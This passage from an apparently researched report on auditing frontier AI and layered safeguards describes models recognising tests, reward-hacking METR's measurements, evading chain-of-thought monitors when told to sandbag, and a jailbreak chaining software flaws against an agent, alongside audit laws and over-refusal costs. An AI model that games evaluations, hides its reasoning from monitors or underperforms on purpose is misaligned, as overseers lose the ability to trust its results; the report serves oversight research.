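Running more tests does not remove this error. Normally, 1,000 independent tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model recognised 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 are informative, and they support an upper limit of about 3%. The auditor usually does not know which 100 these are.

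The main evidence that a model recognises a test is what it writes in its chain of thought. In UK AISI's sabotage tests, GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of runs in one experiment and 9% in another. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found comments about being tested in 16% of its samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the lower figure is not clearly an improvement. The newer model may recognise just as many tests but mention it less often.

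Recognizing a test can also distort a model's results in ways that are hard to predict. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. A model that mistakes a test of honesty for a test of skill might guess when it would otherwise have admitted not knowing the answer. The auditor would then record dishonesty that might be rare in real use.

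A model may also try to score well without doing the task as intended. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, detected so much of this "cheating" by GPT-5.6 Sol that it considered its usual measurement unreliable. It instead used other test results and incident reports from OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. This case shows why auditors benefit from access to a company's records as well as its model.

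Making tests more realistic helps, but an agent can find clues the testers overlooked. In 2026, UK AISI placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a closed testing environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' real programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI says awareness of being tested still limits what its alignment results prove.

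Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful for spotting when a model recognises a test. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. This does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but an auditor could not rule that out from the chain of thought alone. Auditors can also look for signs of recognition in the activations, though the *AuditBench* results suggest that tools for doing this are not yet dependable. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its real use after release, if the developer keeps the logs and agrees to share them.

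## What audits have changed and who requires them

UK AISI's tests prompted OpenAI to block several jailbreaks before it launched GPT-5.6. Such clear effects are uncommon in the public record, and few laws require a developer to hire an auditor or to act on the auditor's findings.

### How developers respond to outside findings

The main evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. It covers 449 reports on leading models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a problem with an identifiable model or developer that could be a real hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

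The researchers then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. A response had to be a specific, publicly documented measure, such as a change to the model or a limit on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding and that was proportionate to the risk. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

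Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that had no documented response. A company may fix a fault quietly to avoid advertising a weakness, or fix it in the next model without mentioning who found it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of these 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57%, not 14%. A documented response may also be a change the company had already planned, or one that doesn't work. The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders usually cannot check what happened to a finding, but weaker evidence about how often companies act.

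The sample consists of published evaluations, so it tells us little about full audits, in which the auditor can also question staff and read internal documents. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the study and the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. This overlap does not affect the counts, but it could affect judgments about whether a response was proportionate.

Some responses to audits are fast and well documented. In 2025, testers from the US Commerce Department found a way past the protections of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. Their attack combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Software flaws are probably easier to fix than a model's tendency to deceive, because an engineer can correct the code and repeat the attack to test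 the fix.

The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend borrowing those industries' formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes. For instance, a developer might have 60 days to answer a serious finding in writing, and the evaluator would then repeat the test and publish the result.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

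An older law, New York City's Local Law 144, shows what can go wrong when audits are compulsory. The city has enforced it since July 2023, and it covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

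The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it recommends 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit results from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer that uses no such software has nothing to publish. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software helps "substantially" enough to count, and an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the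 law.

The penalties give employers little reason to publish a bad result. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each, though the fines can add up because each day of use counts as a separate violation. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth far more.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, although a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases.

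Laws on advanced AI can avoid part of this problem by using revenue or computing power to define which companies they cover. Both are easier to check than how much an employer relies on a piece of software. These laws also cover far fewer companies, so a regulator could look at every one without waiting for complaints.

### What current laws require of AI developers

Illinois was the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

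California and New York chose disclosure instead. Their laws, described in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025). The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that sign the chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they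 searched early and found nobody qualified.

| Rules | Who has to comply | Assessment by outsiders | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit | Every year from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | None required, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | With each new frontier model |
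| New York RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | No annual audit required | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it, for models with systemic risk | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Before the model goes on the market |

The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. New York allows 72 hours and California normally 15 days, while the European code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Incident reports and audits complement each other. A report can reach the authorities within days, but the developer writes it. An auditor who reads the developer's logs might find incidents that the developer never reported.

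Fines in California can reach $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the limit would be $300 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that one moderate-level audit costs about $1 million, so if a state fined companies that amount for skipping an audit, they would have little financial reason to comply.

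### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for audits but has not required them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

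*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments. Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and make sure the company acts on them.

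This arrangement addresses one weakness in the Belfer study's findings by making a particular group of directors responsible for the response. It does not require the company to publish the auditor's findings or its own response, so outsiders might still be unable to tell what changed.

The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

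| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

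A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would check. That could be useful if the auditor points out gaps in a draft, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging partly its own work. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The commitment on the board committee is weaker still, because each company only "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

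Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. In Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, says the accord balances regulation with the freedom innovation needs. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, is sceptical of relying so much on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, wants legal liability and regulation instead. The accord states that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense.

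### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has already begun one programme that it presents as meeting the accord. On November 16, 2026, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An embedded assessor works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents.

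METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outsiders need this kind of access to find risks within a company, such as those behind the Hugging Face breakout.

The new assessments are narrower than a full audit. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months with limited access. They will study whether models, during training, tests or OpenAI's own use of them, try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. They will also study whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses after training to look for deception, manipulation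 and reward hacking. If those tests miss a problem, OpenAI's published results may look better than they should, so checking the tests can be more useful than running another test.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but welcomes the programme, calling the partners credible and noting that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the accord, which requires less than Altman promised.

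Assessors' right to publish matters as much as their access. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withheld some logs, Apollo could then tell readers that its conclusions did not cover them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay protects users while engineers repair a flaw that attackers could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

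### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers usually choose their outside assessors and sometimes fund them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards. Developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves. A small group of recurring organisations did the rest, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The figures include only disclosed relationships, so they may understate the financial ties.

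An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to accept a narrow scope or soften a conclusion. Even if every auditor is honest, a company's freedom to choose among them can distort the result. Suppose each of five auditors has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, independently of the others. If a regulator assigns one at random, the company has a 30% chance of a favourable report. If the company can hear a preliminary opinion from all five and hire the most lenient, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

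Financial audits have the same conflict, because companies pay their own auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, American law barred auditors of listed companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. An audit can still have value when the audited company pays for it, but the auditor's independence depends on enforced rules. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which are a start, although the audited company publishes these rules itself.

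The accord has no comparable rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent quality checks. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes is easy to confirm from the accord's four commitments.

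Other assessors have commercial interests too. Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do. Both could benefit if audits led more companies to believe they need such tools.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht identifies a different bias: evaluators have a reason to look for alarming capabilities in new models and neglect duller work, because alarming findings attract attention from the media and on social media. Leicht suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses with less attachment to a cause, while governments and civil society decide which evaluations to commission. This would stop the same organisation from campaigning for compulsory tests and then selling them. However, a purely commercial evaluator would depend even more on its customers, so the proposal works only if developers do not commission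 the evaluations.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a new body to accredit and fund assessors. This would weaken the financial tie between auditors and developers, but the clearinghouse would need protection from its own funders.

Government testing does not guarantee independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Private evaluators also face political suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. A mix of auditors with different funders would make it harder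 for one set of interests to influence every result.

### Standards, qualified people and results that expire

Auditors also need standards to audit against. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarised public comments that complained of an immature field with no agreed standards, an underdeveloped science of measurement and poor access to models. More than a year later, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found that many questions remained about the science and the evaluators' independence.

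Supporters can reply that standards improve with use, and that waiting for perfect ones would leave developers to judge themselves. Auditors can already check some plain facts, such as whether a company launched a model before its safety team approved it. For harder questions, such as whether a model would sabotage its successors, a careful auditor should describe the evidence rather than give a simple pass mark. Under the accord, the six companies will also meet regularly to develop standards. They know their systems best, but they have an interest in standards they can easily meet.

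The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company might cite a narrow but favourable audit in court as proof that it took reasonable care, even though the auditor never examined the feature that hurt someone.

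The supply of auditors is also limited. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says that most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the companies that build the models. It supports the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would attract engineers and auditors to the field by creating steady demand for independent verification. The commentary also argues that "the missing piece isn't technical talent", pointing to organisations such as METR. Both points can be true if a few capable groups exist but cannot serve the whole industry.

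In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo Research's team will spend up to 24 person-months (six people for four months) on one kind of risk at one company. Doing the same at all six companies that signed the accord would take up to 144 person-months, or 12 people working for a year, and would not cover biological weapons, cyberattacks or the security of the weights. An auditor also needs two kinds of skill. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, whereas traditional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and records. Mixed teams could help, and governments can give firms time to train staff, as Illinois has done by delaying its first audits until 2028.

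Even a good audit can soon go out of date. An audit of Claude Fable 5's biology filters, for example, would have been outdated within weeks. The annual audits that Illinois requires are therefore better suited to things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, than to filters that a developer may soon replace.

More frequent checks can fill some of the gap. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, a widely used examination of how a company protects data, with technical tests of agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests would still miss a fault introduced and removed between tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a certificate lapse after a major change, which would catch more faults if the developer reports the change.

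### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded assessor depends on employees willing to speak openly. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open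 disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator could share something through the wrong channel or without permission. A company could enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI treated similar cases to judge which explanation is right.

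The dispute can affect later audits whoever is right. If staff do not know which conversations with an assessor might get them fired, they are likely to say less, and the assessor may mistake their silence for a lack of problems. OpenAI's November protocols have sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes. To reassure staff, such rules would have to state in advance what employees may share and with whom, and protect anyone who follows them. An assessor could also interview staff privately and publicly report any attempt by the company to interfere.

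## What developers combine in practice and what it costs

Developers that host their own models now use almost every kind of safeguard at once, and adjust how strict each one is based on what the model can do and who is using it. Developers that publish their models' weights have far fewer options.

### Three models compared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Both are hosted models. Anthropic has since launched a successor to Fable 5.1 with the same arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two versions, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the public version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once customers have the model. SecureBio,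 an independent group that assesses biological risks, provides further evidence about Astra in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

The open-weight example is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Newer open-weight models are more capable, but OpenAI's model card for this one covers both its safeguards and its risk tests.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | gpt-oss-120b, once downloaded |
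|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Documented: data filtering, and training towards Claude's constitution. Not disclosed in the card's section on training: whether the filtering removed dangerous biology | Documented: refusals of harmful biology requests by the model itself | Documented: removal of some dangerous data, and training to refuse. Users can undo the refusals |
| Filters | Documented: classifiers for biology and cybersecurity that switch to a weaker model | Documented: classifiers that block biology requests | Cannot be enforced |
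| Settings | Documented: default temperature and top-p only | Not disclosed in OpenAI's guide to GPT-6, which does not cover this model | Cannot be enforced; OpenAI only recommends values |
| Weights | Documented: controls against theft, though not against the most capable attackers | Press reports put OpenAI's security at or just below RAND's level 3 | Cannot apply, because the weights are public |
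| Monitoring | Documented: threat intelligence, a bug bounty and rapid responses to jailbreaks | Documented: monitoring of internal and customer use | Cannot be enforced |
| Outside testing | Documented: METR, and outside experts in biology and chemistry | Documented: SecureBio tested it with and without filters | Documented: experts reviewed the method of the risk tests |

OpenAI cannot enforce four of the six measures on a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b. A company that hosts the model for its own customers can add filters and monitoring, but a person who wants to misuse the model will not add them.

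A developer may also leave its public safeguards switched off inside the company. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If it is right, it already had adequate protection but was not using it where the agents were running.

### From a capability test to a required safeguard

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, each company defines abilities that would make a catastrophe much more likely, tests its models for them, and applies a set of protections if a model has or might have one.

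Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser filters. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a set of virology questions, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. But on a test of designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Even the lower level of concern requires meeting them for all ten. Two chemists who worked with the model rated its help as comparable to that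 of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four.

Anthropic judged from these results that the model may have CB-1 abilities and treated it as if it did. That decision requires real-time classifiers, controls on who can get an exemption from them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, a rapid response to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic says that once the required protections are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort but gives outsiders less information about how far past the threshold a model is.

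Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, because the model rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company still restricted access to some advanced research biology as a precaution.

The CB-2 decision depends more on judgment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult research projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Fixing a number in advance would make it harder for a company to change the threshold when a launch is close, but the number could be wrong, since nobody has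 shown that scores in such exercises predict success in a laboratory.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development as well for models rated Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and applied the matching safeguards, even though it lacked definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

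To test a worst case, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and found that it still fell short of the High threshold. If the model had reached High, OpenAI could not have required classifiers or account monitoring on other people's computers. Whether an open-weight model reaches the threshold therefore nearly determines whether its developer releases it.

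### One biological request, step by step

No public test compares the three sets of safeguards directly. GPT-6.2 Astra has the most useful evidence for tracing a request through its safeguards, because SecureBio tested some of the layers separately. Suppose a person asks the model to help get an order for dangerous genetic material past DNA suppliers' screening.

Safeguards vary by account. An ordinary customer gets all of them, while a vetted researcher may get a version with looser biology filters. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-sciences model with trust-based access. If a dishonest applicant passes the vetting, or someone steals a researcher's login, the later safeguards have to prevent misuse without some of the filters.

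The classifiers act next for ordinary customers. SecureBio found that all three versions with production safeguards blocked every request of this kind. A jailbreak might still get a request past the classifiers, and then the model's own training has to stop it.

That layer nearly failed in an early pre-release variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which refused only 2.1% of the requests when the biology classifiers were switched off. Earlier pre-release models had refused them all. In some cases the variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and went on helping. SecureBio warned that a user could apply the same help to the dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

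The repair matters most when the classifiers miss a request. If they missed one in 100, 100 of every 10,000 requests would reach the model. At its refusal rate, the early variant would have helped with about 98 of those. The updated variant refused every request in the test, but a request disguised well enough to get past a classifier may also be harder for the model to recognise.

If the model does help, monitoring may flag the conversation afterwards. OpenAI can then close the account, look for linked accounts and, in a serious case, contact the authorities, but it cannot take back an answer the person has already copied.

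The last barriers are outside the AI company. The supplier may reject the order, and the person still has to make the material work in a laboratory. The supplier's screening is not dependable, since a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored about 70% on SecureBio's test of the ability to evade it. But high scores may overstate the danger. Anthropic plans to drop an older SecureBio test of the same skill because it doubts that good scores mean the designs would work biologically.

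### When another company builds the product

Many people use these models through other companies' products. Suppose a travel insurer builds a claims assistant on Fable 5.1. Anthropic controls the weights, the trained refusals, and the biology and cybersecurity filters. The insurer writes the system prompt, chooses which customer records the assistant can read, and decides whether the assistant can pay a claim without human approval. A biology filter would not stop the assistant from paying thousands of false claims if nobody had set a limit on payments.

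A company that builds on a model can also lose protection without noticing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its own website, Claude.ai, because the system prompt there contains safety instructions. A company that uses the model through the programming interface writes its own prompt, so it has to include similar instructions. It should also test the finished product, since the developer's published results may come from a different prompt, a different level of reasoning or a version without the insurer's tools.

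Contracts assign some of this responsibility. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits some uses and sets extra requirements for others that are high-risk. Anthropic can close an account that breaks the policy, but it sees only the traffic that reaches the model, so it can't check whether an employee at the insurer reviews each large payment.

The European Union's AI Act also divides duties by role. The developer of a general-purpose model must document its abilities and limits for companies that build on it. A company that turns the model into a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, counts as the provider of that system and must meet the provider's duties once those rules apply. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation.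 Ordinary fine-tuning rarely comes close to that, so the original developer usually keeps its duties for the model, while the company building on it is responsible for the product.

Developers who download a model's weights have to do much more themselves. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b warns that companies may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's hosted services. A small company that downloads the model to save money may have no one who knows how to do this.

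### Compute, staff and delay

Filters are now cheap to run. Anthropic's latest published design adds about 1% to the computing cost of the model it protects. Searching for weaknesses can cost far more. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of graphics chip time. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, which a company with billions in revenue can still afford.

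Few staffing figures are public, but the details of some tests indicate part of the labour involved. The research-planning exercise for Mythos 5.2 had two scenarios, each with 16 participants who were given 16 hours for the task. That is up to 512 hours of skilled labour, not counting the exercise's graders and designers. The exercise covered one of several risk categories for one model, and Anthropic released three generations of Fable between June and November.

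SecureBio's dates give a rough idea of the delay. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and reported its first findings on October 30. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17. The process took 22 days. OpenAI was presumably preparing the launch in other ways at the same time, so outside testing may have delayed the release by less than that, or not at all.

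A company can shorten the delay by accepting more false refusals. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. With more time, Anthropic might have made the filters more accurate. It launched the model in June and improved the biology filter in August, and users had to deal with the false refusals in the meantime.

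### Refused work and restricted access

Fable 5's filters interrupted few sessions at launch, but they affected some users more than others. A virologist might trigger them every day, even after the August update, while a novelist might never do so.

Filters can also affect work outside the subject they cover. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. The two versions have identical weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well.

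Vetted access restores some of the lost ability to people with a good reason to use it. Anthropic has separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity, and an exemption in one field need not apply in the other. When Fable 5 launched, The Decoder reported a plan to let selected researchers use it without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters on. Such programmes favour people at established institutions. An independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poorer country may have an equally good project but find that much harder to prove.

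Monitoring also reduces privacy. Upstox reports that Anthropic began requiring business customers' data on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, for safety and security purposes only. A law firm that had promised its clients immediate deletion would have had to change the promise or choose another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention among the customer complaints the new release was meant to address.

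### Safeguards that interfere with each other

A safeguard against one harm can weaken protection against another. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, a less capable model takes over. That model has less dangerous knowledge but may be easier to attack. According to paddo, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in one set of Anthropic's tests had worked against the replacement model. A developer that adds a fallback therefore has to test it as carefully as the main model.

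Effective filters can also hide a fault in a model's training. Anyone who tested only the production versions of GPT-6.2 Astra would have missed the fault in its training. That fault would have mattered most to vetted users, whose version may lack the filters.

Training a model to refuse can distort the tests used to decide which safeguards it needs, because refusals lower its scores, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, but Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

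### What competition does to the choice

In June 2026, Anthropic added a safeguard to Fable 5 that was partly about competition. Willison (2026) quotes the system card, which described measures to make Claude less effective at helping develop advanced language models. Anthropic said it did this because recent models can speed up their own development, but it also noted that its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models.

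The biology and cybersecurity filters notify users when they act, but this safeguard did not. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes AI researchers' angry response to the plan to degrade answers subtly. They complained about fairness, and also that a researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard has degraded the answer. A hidden safeguard would also make outside tests of the model less reliable. Anthropic revised the card two days after the launch and wrote in its changelog that the replaced text described an "initial version" of the safeguard.

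More often, competition pushes companies to loosen safeguards, since customers who meet too many false refusals can switch to a rival. Suppose a stricter filter would cost a company $20 million a year in lost business and prevent $50 million of harm, but only $5 million of that harm would fall on the company, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Society would benefit overall from the filter, but the company would lose $15 million by adopting it alone. If all its rivals had to use an equally strict filter, fewer customers would leave and the cost would fall. Google's framework reflects this problem but doesn't solve it, since it lets the company accept weaker security for its weights if others do the same.

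Some improvements avoid the conflict between safety and usefulness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Companies have a commercial reason to fund such improvements because customers notice right away when a model refuses less often. They have much less reason to fund protections that customers never see, such as a hardware limit on how fast model weights can be transferred out of the building.

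## Whether several safeguards protect better than one

Developers use several safeguards because they expect the combination to fail much less often than the best single safeguard. Measurements from 2026 suggest that combining safeguards can help, but often much less than multiplying their failure rates would predict, because safeguards tend to miss the same cases.

### The argument for redundancy

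Because every safety technique fails under some conditions, Dung and Mai doubt that any one of them is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. But if a developer uses several techniques that could each prevent the catastrophe alone, it occurs only when all of them fail at once.

They illustrate this with a single technique that fails 1% of the time and ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail only once in 10 billion cases (0.1¹⁰). If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one fails the others do too, they all fail 10% of the time, and the developer would be better off with the single technique.

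No test could confirm the optimistic figure, because a tester would need about 30 billion cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10 billion. A developer who claims such a rate is therefore assuming that the safeguards fail independently, and needs separate evidence for that assumption.

### How to calculate a joint failure

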